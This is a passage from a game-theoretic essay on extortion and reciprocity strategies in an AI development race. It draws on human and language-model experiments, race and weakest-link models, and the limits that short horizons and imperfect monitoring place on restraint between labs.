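Such a model would probably have even more trouble with extortion. Once both sides are racing, an extortioner's record is identical to that of an opponent that always races, so the model could learn that she rewards restraint only by trying it, probably several times. Das and Dube's model seldom reconsidered. When it did recognise that an opponent always cooperated, it exploited that opponent. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23.

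Small differences in set-up may change such results. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, warn that the wording of the instructions strongly affects how a model plays, so they tried several versions and kept the one that gave the most consistent results. They compared models with people, but only ten people took part, and their paper gives contradictory accounts of whether the models or the people adapted faster. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests how robust such simulations are, using ten-round games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models play against copies of themselves or against four simple fixed opponents, none of which is an extortioner.

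## What unequal power, a prize for winning and a shared disaster change

The students who refused to cooperate with extortionate programs lost a few euros, and so did the programs. That experiment left out three conditions that AI developers may face: a prize for finishing ahead, the power to drop the other side, and a disaster that threatens both. Three further experiments with German students each add one of these conditions, and in all three some players kept taking more than their share. How far the results apply to AI depends on how each condition changes the rival's choices.

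### A prize for finishing ahead

Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired 102 first-year biology students in Kiel for 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were the same as in the 2014 experiment, but the students played each other instead of a computer. Fifteen pairs played without a prize. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than the partner over the whole game, and both players knew who that was. In the remaining 18 pairs, either player could win the €10.

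| | No prize | One player could win it | Either player could win it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| **Rounds in which both defected** | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| **Earnings per player and round, without the prize** | 23.1 cents | 18.9 cents | 19.0 cents |

Partners often responded to exploitation by defecting, as the students in 2014 had, but this time it did not work. The players who finished ahead cooperated no more readily in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30, and when only one player could win, almost all of them became less cooperative. Their partners' defections reduced their earnings so much that they made less from the game itself than generous players did in the pairs without a prize, so extortion was profitable only because of the €10. In the pairs without a prize, Becks and Milinski found no extortioners, and nine of the thirty players met their criteria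 for generosity.

The finding that extortioners were stubborn is less certain than the finding that cooperation fell. Becks and Milinski counted as extortioners only players who had finished at least 10% ahead, and a player who gave way to her partner's resistance would probably have lost that lead and been left out. The fall in cooperation does not depend on how they classified players. They also acknowledge that the play was not extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense.

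For AI developers, the prize might be a dominant market position, or the decisive military lead that Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence. Such a prize would weaken the defences available to Lab B. If Lab B uses the generous rule with a factor of 2, Lab A earns the most, 3 a round, by demanding nothing extra. To finish 10% ahead, Lab A has to accept 2.75 a round while Lab B gets 2.50, so it gives up 0.25 a round for the lead. On the same scale, the students' prize was worth about 2 a round.

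Tit-for-tat does better. A lab using it never falls more than 5 points behind, and Lab A can keep that lead only by continuing to race, which earns each lab 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. A prize would have to be worth about 2 points a round to justify that, and the students' prize was just large enough.

A prize that either lab can win also gives Lab B a reason to refuse unfair terms. With an extortion factor of 2, Lab B's payoff is 1.25 higher per round if it always restrains than if it always races. But if restraining guarantees that Lab B loses the prize and racing gives it an even chance of winning, racing is the better reply once the prize is worth more than 2.5 per round. Press and Dyson's argument that a selfish rival will give in leaves out such a prize, because it is based only on the payoffs from the rounds.

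*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offered a far larger prize. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, about fifty times what each player earned in a round when both were unsafe. The winner's risk of losing everything grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants often chose the unsafe option even at a 90% maximum, and their choices did not differ significantly between 60% and 90%. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. A lab that races a little to stay ahead could therefore push its rival toward unsafe choices both by racing and by being ahead.

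### The power to replace a partner

*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) gave one player in each group a stronger position. This "double player" played 60 rounds of a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners, who did not play each other. In 17 groups, these were the only players. In 29 others, a third partner sat out and earned nothing, and every ten rounds the double player could swap an active partner for the one sitting out. The payoffs were again 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents.

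Hilbe and colleagues called a double player an extortioner if she cooperated clearly less than her partners and the more cooperative partner earned more than the other. Of the 29 double players who could replace partners, 13 met both conditions, compared with only 1 of the 17 who could not.

| Groups with replacement | Double player's cooperation | Partners' cooperation | Double player's earnings | Partners' earnings |
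|---|---|---|---|---|
| **13 with an extortioner** | 37% | 59% | 27.1 cents | 16.1 cents |
| **16 without** | 52% | 52% | 22.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

Per interaction, the extortioners gained about 2.8 times as much as their partners above the 10 cents for mutual defection. The partners probably put up with this because they could be replaced. A partner who cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer had a 51% chance of being replaced, compared with 17% for one who cooperated more. The few who openly resisted an extortioner were soon replaced, and in questionnaires afterwards many of the replaced players seemed to regret it.

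The power to replace partners also increased cooperation. Counting both sides, players cooperated in about 40% of choices without it and 50% with it. Within the groups that had it, cooperation was about 48% with an extortioner and 52% without one, so extortion mostly changed who benefited. Sixteen of the 29 powerful players did not take advantage of their position.

According to the theory, power helps an extortioner by worsening her partner's best alternative, which lets her restrain less often. A partner who always restrains earns 3 in each round in which she restrains too, and 0 in the others. He will accept this only if his average payoff is at least as good as his best alternative, so she has to restrain in a share of rounds equal to that alternative's payoff divided by 3. That is a third of rounds if the alternative is mutual racing, worth 1, and none if it is the bench, worth 0.

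This is bad for safety if the powerful side is the one that needs restraining, because the more power it has over others, the less restraint it has to show in return for theirs.

Control over advanced chips, cloud computing or access to a large market resembles the power to replace a partner. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) notes that leading developers and states have disproportionate leverage. A government that allocates scarce chips among foreign buyers could favour those that show restraint, and give the rest of the supply to others in the queue. A small lab that rents its computing power is similarly exposed, because its provider may be able to serve other customers instead.

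The comparison does not hold between leaders. The United States can cut off China's supply of American chips, but it cannot put another rival in China's place, and China would go on developing AI with the chips it had. Suppose the cut lowered China's payoff from racing from 1 to 0.5. The United States would then have to restrain itself in at least a sixth of rounds, instead of a third, to make restraint worthwhile for China. It would be in a stronger position, but it would still have to offer something. Unlike a player on the bench in Kiel, who could do no harm, a developer that loses its suppliers may also become more reckless and harder to monitor.

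### A disaster that everyone shares

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports a game inspired by climate negotiations. Each player began with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. The group's target was half of its starting money, so a fair share was €20 each. If the group reached the target, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90% chance of losing all of it.

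The 630 students played in three formats, with 15 groups in each: six players, 18 players, or 18 players divided into six "countries" of three, each with a representative who decided for all three. Every group played three games, and countries could replace their representatives between games. In all but one of the 135 games, somebody paid less than the fair share. The other players covered the shortfall in 73 of them:

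| Games in which others covered the shortfall, out of 15 | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six players** | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| **Six representatives** | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| **18 players** | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The figure of 73 is nearly the same as the number of groups that reached the target, so the change between games is better evidence of extortion. Players who paid at least a fair share paid more as the games went on, while those who paid less did not significantly increase their contributions, and the gap in earnings grew. Of the 42 selfish representatives whom voters kept in office, 34 were selfish again in the next game. In groups of 18, players did not pay significantly more when others paid less, perhaps because one person has little influence on so many.

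*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* also proves that a player can deliberately extort in this game by paying a fixed fraction of the others' average contribution in the previous round. If the fraction is one half and the other five players in a group of six make sure the target is reached, the extortioner pays about €11 over the game and the others pay about €22 each.

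At a 90% risk she could even pay nothing. The other five would each have to pay €24, leaving them €16, which is still better than the €4 they could expect if nobody paid. With two such players, the remaining four would each pay €30 and keep €10. With three, the others would have to pay everything they had, so they would do better to let the group fail.

Players may have tolerated more exploitation here than in the prisoner's dilemma because they lose more by refusing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a student who refuses an extortionate program with a factor of 3 sees their payoff fall by about half, from 1.91 a round to 1. Here, a player who lets the group fail goes from €16 to an expected €4.

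### Extortion by the less cautious side

A player who pays less in this game relies on the others' fear of the disaster. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proves that in an equilibrium that just meets the target, no player pays more than her starting money times the risk of disaster. At a 90% risk, a player with €40 will pay up to €36, which leaves her €4, the same amount she could expect to keep on average if she paid nothing.

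AI developers disagree about the size of the risk, and the same reasoning shows that this favors the less worried developer. Suppose Lab A and Lab B have 40 units each and must raise 40 between them to prevent a disaster. Lab A thinks the risk of disaster if they fail is 25%, so it would expect to keep 30 and will pay at most 10. Lab B thinks the risk is 90%, so it would expect to keep only 4 and will pay up to 36. Any split in which Lab A pays between 4 and 10 and Lab B pays the rest is stable, so Lab B pays at least three quarters of the total.

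A shared disaster gives a careless lab the advantage over a careful one, which undermines the hope that careful labs could use extortion to restrain careless ones. The careful lab cannot easily threaten to stop its safety work, because by its own estimate it would suffer more from the result than the lab it was trying to influence. A developer may even gain from sounding less worried than it is. If its chief executive publicly warns of the danger, rivals can infer that the lab will probably keep working on safety even if they do not.

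Even unconditional effort can lead others to do less. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models a similar game in which players who copy whoever earns more play alongside artificial agents that never change their behaviour. When the risk is high and the agents contribute little, the adapting players contribute more to compensate. When the agents contribute a lot, the adapting players contribute much less. This is a mathematical model, but by analogy, a lab that publishes its safety research and asks for nothing in return may lead its rivals to do less of their own.

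### When one reckless developer is enough

In all of these games the players' contributions add up, so a careful player can make up for what a careless one fails to contribute. This assumption is reasonable for some dangers. For example, if AI disrupts the job market mainly because companies adopt it very quickly, one large lab slowing down helps a little even if its rivals don't.

If a lab loses control of a dangerous system, however, its rivals' caution does not undo the damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues similarly that strong security at one company does little if a competitor releases a vulnerable system that criminals can use. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the outcome depends on the lowest contribution, not the total.

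Suppose the climate game worked this way and every player had to pay €20 to prevent the disaster. If one player paid only €10, nobody else could make up the difference, so the others' best reply would be to pay nothing. She would then expect to keep €3, compared with €20 if everyone had paid in full. A player who wants only to keep her money therefore has no reason to underpay. A player who thinks the danger is small, or who wants something that the others' losses can't take away, might still do it.

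In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), the prize for winning gives players a motive to loosen restrictions. Each player decides how loosely to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but past some unknown level it causes a catastrophe for everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the loosest choice. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for the prize, and a more powerful technology gives a better chance of winning.

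A player with tighter restrictions than a rival lowers his chance of winning without lowering the danger, so he loosens them until they match the rival's. In equilibrium all players choose the same level of restriction, and only the preferences of the most reckless player determine how safe that level can be. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium too, as mutual racing is in a stag hunt.

In Polborn's numerical example the danger rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen. The risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then

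1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)],

where N is the number of players, π is the most reckless player's value for the prize, if a catastrophe costs 1, and α measures how decisive an advantage in power is. Take π = 0.1, so that everyone thinks a catastrophe is at least ten times as bad as winning is good. With α = 3, a lab that is 10% more powerful than its only rival wins 57% of the time. With α = 30, it wins 95% of the time.

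| Number of labs | Risk of catastrophe if α = 3 | Risk if α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 6.7% | 42% |
| **3** | 6.1% | 39% |
| **5** | 4.5% | 32% |
| **10** | 2.6% | 21% |

A lone developer would take no risk. Two rivals are the worst case, since a small gain in power is less likely to beat nine competitors than to beat one. In the repeated public goods game, by contrast, restraint becomes harder as the group grows. Whether a two-country race is safer than one among ten companies therefore depends on which kind of danger dominates.

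One reckless player is enough to raise the risk for everyone. If one of two labs valued the prize at 0.5 instead of 0.1, with α = 3, the risk would rise from 6.7% to 23%, however cautious the other lab was. Extortion here takes the form of the careless lab pulling the careful one down to its own level of safety. The careless lab cannot extract extra safety from the careful one, because extra safety would not reduce the risk.

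A working paper by Polborn, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda, announced by UChicago Harris (2026), gives some hope that a careful lab could lead by example. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off. Polborn's earlier example supports only the first claim. If one of two labs binds itself to restrictions that would carry a 5% risk instead of 6.7%, the other lab's best reply carries a risk of about 6.1%, so the race becomes slightly safer. But the committed lab now wins only about 35% of the time, and its expected payoff falls from −0.020 to −0.028, so it would need some other reason to commit.

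With weakest-link dangers, where one lab's racing is enough to cause a disaster, even successful extortion would leave some risk. With an extortion factor of 2, Lab A would still race in 25% of rounds against a fully restrained Lab B. Suppose each round lasts three months and carries a 1% risk of disaster if at least one lab races. Constant racing would then carry a 33% risk over ten years. Successful extortion would reduce this to about 10% with a factor of 2, 14% with a factor of 3 and 20% with a factor of 10, while fair terms would remove it. Successful extortion would therefore be a good deal safer than a race, but all the remaining risk would come from Lab A.

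Nobody knows where the dangerous level lies, which makes matters worse. Carlsson, Ek and Lange, in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, had groups of ten students contribute to avoid a loss of €15 each. In some groups the total contribution had to reach a threshold, and in others each member's contribution did. Where each member had to reach the threshold, groups were very successful if they knew exactly where it was, but almost all failed if they knew only the range in which it lay. Where only the total mattered, this uncertainty made no significant difference.

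Non-binding pledges helped in both kinds of group, but helped most where everyone had to reach the threshold. The students were more likely to keep a promise if others had made similar ones. This gives some support to AI companies' joint statements about slowing down, although the students had no prize to win by breaking their word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the opposite pressure on countries, which may feel they have to choose between safety measures and progress, particularly if they believe others are not taking comparable measures.

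### Language models that share a disaster

Language models seem to respond to a shared risk differently from people. Huynh and colleagues had five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B) play the six-player climate game 3,950 times, varying the risk from zero to certainty. If players want the highest average payoff, reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only when the risk is above 50%.

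Four of the five models paid roughly the fair share of 20 at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk, which could only lose them money. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target half the time at a 90% risk and never at 10%. When the researchers told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most paid much less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Several models correctly identified which choice paid more but did not choose it.

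Steady fair sharing broke down easily when different models played together. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed its fair share of exactly 2 in nearly every round, and six copies of it always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six Gemini players, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. All six players choose simultaneously in the last round, so the others could not see the shortfall in time to cover it. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 coped better because they tended to contribute more than they needed to. In the same way as a last-round shortfall, a lab that breaks its restraint just before a decisive step would leave its rivals no time to compensate.

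Huynh and colleagues then simulated which models would spread if users copied the ones that earned more. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, Qwen3-235B won, and it tended to contribute the least. At a 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games after this selection, compared with 76% if models were picked at random. In a population of 30, the model that contributed exactly its fair share won at moderate and high risk, and the switch came at a population of only seven or eight. Extortioners do best in very small populations for a similar reason.

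None of these models faced an extortioner, and the smallest contributor seemed to be following the round number, not a plan. Results for a race with a prize vary even more from model to model. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the AI race with the prize of 100. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano and 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while the share for people was 56%. Some models responded mainly to the opponent's last choice, others to the gap between them or to the level of risk. In a separate test, a small open model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A government that asked such a model whether to accept a rival's terms could get a confident answer based on a mistake about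 who was ahead.

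## How long the race lasts and what rivals can see

Press and Dyson assume an endless game, so the opening moves have no effect on the average scores. An AI race may have only a few rounds left, and each lab has to judge from outside whether its rival is holding back. A short race and poor information limit what an extortioner can enforce and also make fair terms harder to keep.

### Why an extortioner has to open by racing

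Suppose another round follows each round with probability δ. Lab A's average score then gives the first round a weight of 1 − δ, the second a weight of δ(1 − δ), and so on. These weights are also the chances that each round turns out to be the last. In the endless game, Lab A's switches into and out of restraint balance, but here the first move leaves a remainder. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, work out how a player has to allow for it. If Lab A restrains in the first round with probability p₀ and wants to extort with a factor of χ, its probabilities must satisfy:

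- δp₁ = 1 − 2φ(χ − 1) − (1 − δ)p₀
- δp₂ = 1 − φ(4χ + 1) − (1 − δ)p₀
- δp₃ = φ(χ + 4) − (1 − δ)p₀
- δp₄ = −(1 − δ)p₀

The last line would make p₄ negative unless p₀ is zero, so an extortioner has to race in the first round and never restrains after mutual racing. If she opened with restraint, a rival who always raced would gain 5 on her at once, and the game might end before she could win it back.

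The remaining lines set a minimum length for the game. Since p₁ cannot exceed 1, φ must be at least (1 − δ)/(2(χ − 1)). Since p₂ cannot be negative, φ can be at most 1/(4χ + 1). Both are possible only if

δ ≥ (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

The limit on p₃ requires δ ≥ (χ + 4)/(3χ + 2), which is a weaker condition whenever χ is above 1. Ichinose and Masuda (2017) derive the same two conditions differently in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*. They work out what a rule must do against a rival who always restrains and one who always races, then show that any rule meeting these requirements also works against every other rival, including those with longer memories.

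The threshold is 0.86 for a factor of 1.5, 0.78 for a factor of 2 and 0.69 for a factor of 3. It approaches 0.5 as the factor grows, so greedy terms need a shorter game than moderate ones. For any given δ, the lowest factor that Lab A can enforce is (3 − δ)/(4δ − 2):

| Chance of another round | Expected number of rounds | Lowest factor | A's restraint if B always restrains | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
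| **0.95** | 20 | 1.14 | 95% | 2.85 |
| **0.9** | 10 | 1.31 | 89% | 2.68 |
| **0.8** | 5 | 1.83 | 78% | 2.33 |
| **0.7** | 3.3 | 2.88 | 65% | 1.94 |
| **0.6** | 2.5 | 6 | 50% | 1.5 |
| **0.5 or less** | 2 or fewer | none | | |

As the end comes closer, the mild forms of extortion that would produce the most restraint are the first to become impossible. A player can't guarantee exactly equal scores whenever the game can end, because a tit-for-tat player facing a rival who always races loses the first round and never makes up the loss.

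### What the first move is worth

Ichinose and Masuda found that a generous rule needs the same minimum δ as an extortionate rule with the same factor. The two rules can be identical except for the opening move. In an example from Hilbe and colleagues with δ = 0.8, a player who follows the probabilities (1, 1/8, 3/4, 0) is an extortioner with a factor of 2 if she opens by racing, and generous with the same factor if she opens with restraint.

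| What Lab B does | A opens by racing | A opens with restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Always restrains** | A gets 3.5, B gets 2.25 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |
| **Same rule, opens with restraint** | A gets 2.33, B gets 1.67 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |
| **Same rule, opens by racing** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 1.67, B gets 2.33 |
| **Always races** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 0.78, B gets 1.89 |

At δ = 0.8, the labs expect the race to last five rounds. If Lab B always shows restraint, opening by racing raises Lab A's total payoff by 2.5 and lowers Lab B's by 3.75. If Lab B always races, opening with restraint lowers Lab A's total by about 1.1. If both labs use the rule and open by racing, each expects a total of 5 instead of 15.

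The first move matters even more if one round may decide the race. With a factor of 2, an extortionate opening and a fully restrained rival, Lab A has a 25% chance of racing in the last round. The chance that the first round is also the last accounts for 20 of those 25 percentage points, because in this example Lab A never races again once it has held back. With the generous opening, the chance of racing in the last round is zero. If the decisive round is also the most dangerous, the extortionate opening risks racing when it does the most harm, and the race may end before the extortioner gets to the restraint that was supposed to follow.

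Hilbe and colleagues also prove that, in a game that may end, a player who refuses ever to finish behind must never be the first to hold back, whether or not she enforces an exact ratio. If two labs both refuse to finish behind, neither ever holds back.

### A near prize and a distant one

These thresholds leave out any prize for finishing first. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes one. Two teams need W steps to reach supremacy in some area of AI, and the first to finish wins 10,000. In each round, they share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. A safe team spends 1 on precautions, while an unsafe team skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. An unsafe team risks a disaster that wipes out its gains, with a probability proportional to how often it was unsafe. There is also some probability that others find out a team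 was unsafe in a round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

Teams in a population of 100 copy those who earn more. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or play tit-for-tat, which Han and colleagues call conditionally safe. If W is 100, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the market. Always being safe then gains ground against always being unsafe only if the risk of disaster is above 78%, though everyone would be better off safe at any risk above 33%. The threshold is the same for tit-for-tat, so reciprocity doesn't help. A tit-for-tat team is safe in the first round, falls behind a rival that is always unsafe, and then matches its speed without ever catching up.

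*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* used the same payoffs per round, so its figures show how much a tit-for-tat player loses by playing safe in the first round. Pham and colleagues, who gave language models the same race, report that it lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. A tit-for-tat player facing an always unsafe one stays half a step behind for the whole race, loses the prize, and has an expected payoff of about 16.6, compared with 68 before any disaster if both are always unsafe.

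This gets worse with more teams, because a larger group is more likely to include one that is always unsafe. Han and colleagues' formula for N teams puts the threshold at 1 − 1/(1.5 × N × H), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With five teams, the threshold is 94%.

If W is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so the market matters more and losing half a step matters little. When nobody can detect unsafe work, tit-for-tat spreads if the risk is above 25%, while always being safe spreads only if it is above 64%. When detection is very good, always being safe does better than tit-for-tat. Han and colleagues conclude that reciprocity is enough to sustain safety in a long race, even when monitoring is hard.

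That conclusion is too strong. Their payoff table omits the risk a tit-for-tat team runs while retaliating, even though the team is then unsafe in every round but the first. Including that risk raises the threshold from 25% to 50%. Tit-for-tat still beats unconditional safety, but by a smaller margin. Unsafe teams also persist in their simulations of the distant race, where safe and tit-for-tat teams are only slightly more common. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the later version of the paper, drops the claim about reciprocity from its abstract and instead stresses that regulation helps only under certain conditions. It reports that the results hold when a disaster also hurts rivals.

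The real race lies somewhere between these two regimes, but nobody knows where. That depends on how the final prize, spread over the remaining steps, compares with what a lab can earn along the way. Labs act on their beliefs about this, so Han and colleagues warn that announcing the imminent arrival of human-level AI could itself speed up the race and reduce precautions. When a lab chief tells investors that the decisive step is a year away, rivals also hear that there will be little time to repay restraint. Roussel and colleagues model only a single round, but they expect something similar in a longer game, where pausing would make sense until a state had less to gain from further safety work than from getting ahead of its opponent.

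### When a lab misreads its rival

Reciprocity also requires each lab to know what the other did. In *Extortion under Uncertainty*, Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014) let each player see only a signal of the other's move, which is sometimes wrong, and prove that strict extortion is then impossible. After racing, an extortioner must sometimes show restraint if her rival did, but never if he raced. If she can mistake his racing for restraint, she will sometimes show restraint after both have raced, and a rival who always races will get ahead of her.

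An extortioner can still take a fixed multiple of her rival's gains when the labs sometimes misread each other's moves, but she has to measure gains from a baseline above the mutual-racing payoff. Suppose each lab has a 10% chance of misreading the other's last move, and the average payoffs for each pair of actual moves are still 5, 3, 1 and 0. With a factor of 3, Hao and colleagues' equations put the lowest possible baseline at 1.44 instead of 1. A rival that always restrains now gets 2.15 a round instead of 1.91, and the extortioner restrains in 72% of rounds instead of 64%. A rival that always races gets 1.27 to her 0.93. Errors therefore make her more generous, and she is no longer guaranteed to score at least as much as her rival.

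*Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) finds that, in a game that may end, the more often players misread each other, the longer the game has to be for these strategies to exist. The last column below uses the paper's formula for equalizers, the rules that fix a rival's score. The middle column follows from Hao and colleagues' equations for a game without end.

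| Chance of misreading a move | Lowest extortion factor, endless game | Lowest δ for an equalizer |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | any above 1 | 0.50 |
| **5%** | 1.30 | 0.55 |
| **10%** | 1.77 | 0.61 |
| **20%** | 4.33 | 0.77 |
| **29% or more** | none | none |

With 10% errors, an equalizer can set the rival's score only between 1.13 and 2.75, instead of between 1 and 3. The highest score that Press's "enforceable treaty" could set would therefore be 2.75.

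In both models, a player is as likely to mistake restraint for racing as racing for restraint. Between AI labs, mistaking racing for restraint is probably more common, because a lab that races in secret tries to look restrained, while a restrained lab has good reason to show its restraint.

### What a visible record allows

Better information about past behaviour would help labs reciprocate, but it can also help an extortioner. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* reports an experiment in which players earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation only if their partners could see their whole record.

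Only the second player in this game gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. He can extort the first player simply by cooperating at a fixed rate. As long as that rate is above 25%, the first player still earns more by cooperating than by defecting. Subjects kept their role throughout but met a new partner each round.

When the whole record was visible, 52% of the second players who submitted a strategy in advance chose to cooperate three times out of four. When only the last move was visible, 63% of the players choosing round by round and 48% of those submitting strategies also cooperated at a rate that would have been extortionate, but none of them gained from it.

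What a partner can punish depends on how much of the other player's record she can see. If she sees only that he defected last time, she has to punish every defection, including the one in four he intended as his regular share, because otherwise he might as well always defect. If she can see his long-run rate, she can tolerate 75% cooperation and punish anything lower, which gives him a reason to stay at 75%.

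A lab with a public record of holding back three quarters of the time might, in the same way, persuade others to accept the remaining quarter. The parallel is loose, because the first player in this game had nothing to gain by exploiting the second, while a rival lab could gain by exploiting the lab with the record. The comparison is closer for a government that wants developers to hold back and has no model of its own in the race. It would have to decide what rate of restraint it is willing to accept before welcoming a lab's published record.

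### Recognising an extortioner

A record of play should also help Lab B work out whether Lab A is using an extortionate rule. Knight and colleagues turned Press and Dyson's definition into a test. With the usual payoffs and an endless game, a memory-one strategy is extortionate if p₄ is zero, p₂ + p₃ is below 1, and

p₁ = (1 + 2(p₂ + p₃))/3.

The method estimates the four probabilities from the moves, finds the closest extortionate rule and measures the distance to it. In matches of 2,000 rounds, each repeated 60 times, it estimated a true extortion factor of 2 as 1.998 and a true factor of 10 as 10.007.

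Short records are much less useful. Knight and colleagues give an example in which a player using the extortionate rule (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) faces an opponent who alternates for 20 rounds. The player's observed cooperation frequencies were 2 out of 2, 1 out of 5, 3 out of 8 and 0 out of 4, which do not fit the definition of an extortionate strategy. If rivals made one decision a quarter, 20 rounds would take five years.

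Lab B also sees only how Lab A responds to what Lab B actually does. If Lab B always restrains, it learns how often Lab A races after mutual restraint and how often Lab A returns to restraint after racing, but not how Lab A would respond if Lab B raced. Lab B would have to race now and then to find out, which would leave both labs somewhat worse off.

Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament of 204 strategies. Three extortionate strategies, with factors of 2, 3 and 4, outscored their opponents in more than 85% of their matches but finished 200th to 202nd by total score, with about 1.8 points a round. The best strategies averaged 2.94. Several of those had evolved for a high total score, and they cooperated with strong opponents while extorting weak ones. Doing that takes a long memory and a separate policy for each opponent, and a company that moves at one pace can't have a separate policy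 for each rival.

### What labs can check about each other

AI developers can see each other's product releases within hours and can test a released model's safeguards by trying to get around them. They have much less direct knowledge of rivals' training runs and internal-only models. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's pause in the summer of 2026 only when Anthropic disclosed it. In terms of the models above, Anthropic's rivals had been misreading restraint as racing and could not have responded to that restraint in time.

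How good the checking has to be depends on how long the race will last. Suppose Lab B restrains until it catches Lab A racing and then races for good. If Lab B has a chance d of noticing each round of secret racing, Lab A does at least as well by holding back when

d ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

If the race has 20 rounds to come on average, a 5% chance of detection is enough to sustain restraint. The required chance rises to 11% with 10 rounds, 25% with five and 67% with two and a half. Rough monitoring may therefore be enough in a long race but useless in a short one. These percentages assume payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A decisive prize would raise the required chance of detection in every case.

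Labs that respond faster play more rounds in the same race. If both expect the decisive step in about a year and review their pace every quarter, δ is 0.75. They then need to detect 33% of racing each quarter, and the lowest possible extortion factor is 2.25. If they reported and reviewed every month, δ would be 0.92. They would need to detect 9% of racing each month, equivalent to about 25% a quarter, and the lowest factor would fall to 1.25.

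Rough monitoring is enough under the harsh rule, but one false alarm starts a permanent race. If each lab has a 5% chance per round of wrongly concluding that the other raced, this will happen after about ten rounds on average. Forgiveness prevents a permanent race from starting by mistake, but it also reduces the penalty for secret racing, so the labs need better detection.

More rivals add to the problem. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on strong evidence about each of them. If a lab bound by such a promise has four rivals, all of them careful, and judges each correctly 90% of the time, it would judge all four correctly only 66% of the time and mistakenly release itself from the promise the rest of the time.

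Rivals also cannot learn from a lab what the lab itself does not know. The security improvements that OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach did not prevent the September incident, so even an honest report to rivals early that month would have described safeguards that did not work. In December, OpenAI proposed shared checks at agreed limits. Rivals could see whether a developer had passed one much more easily than they could see its training runs, but they would see nothing new between limits, and a check would take place only if the developer admitted that it had reached a limit.
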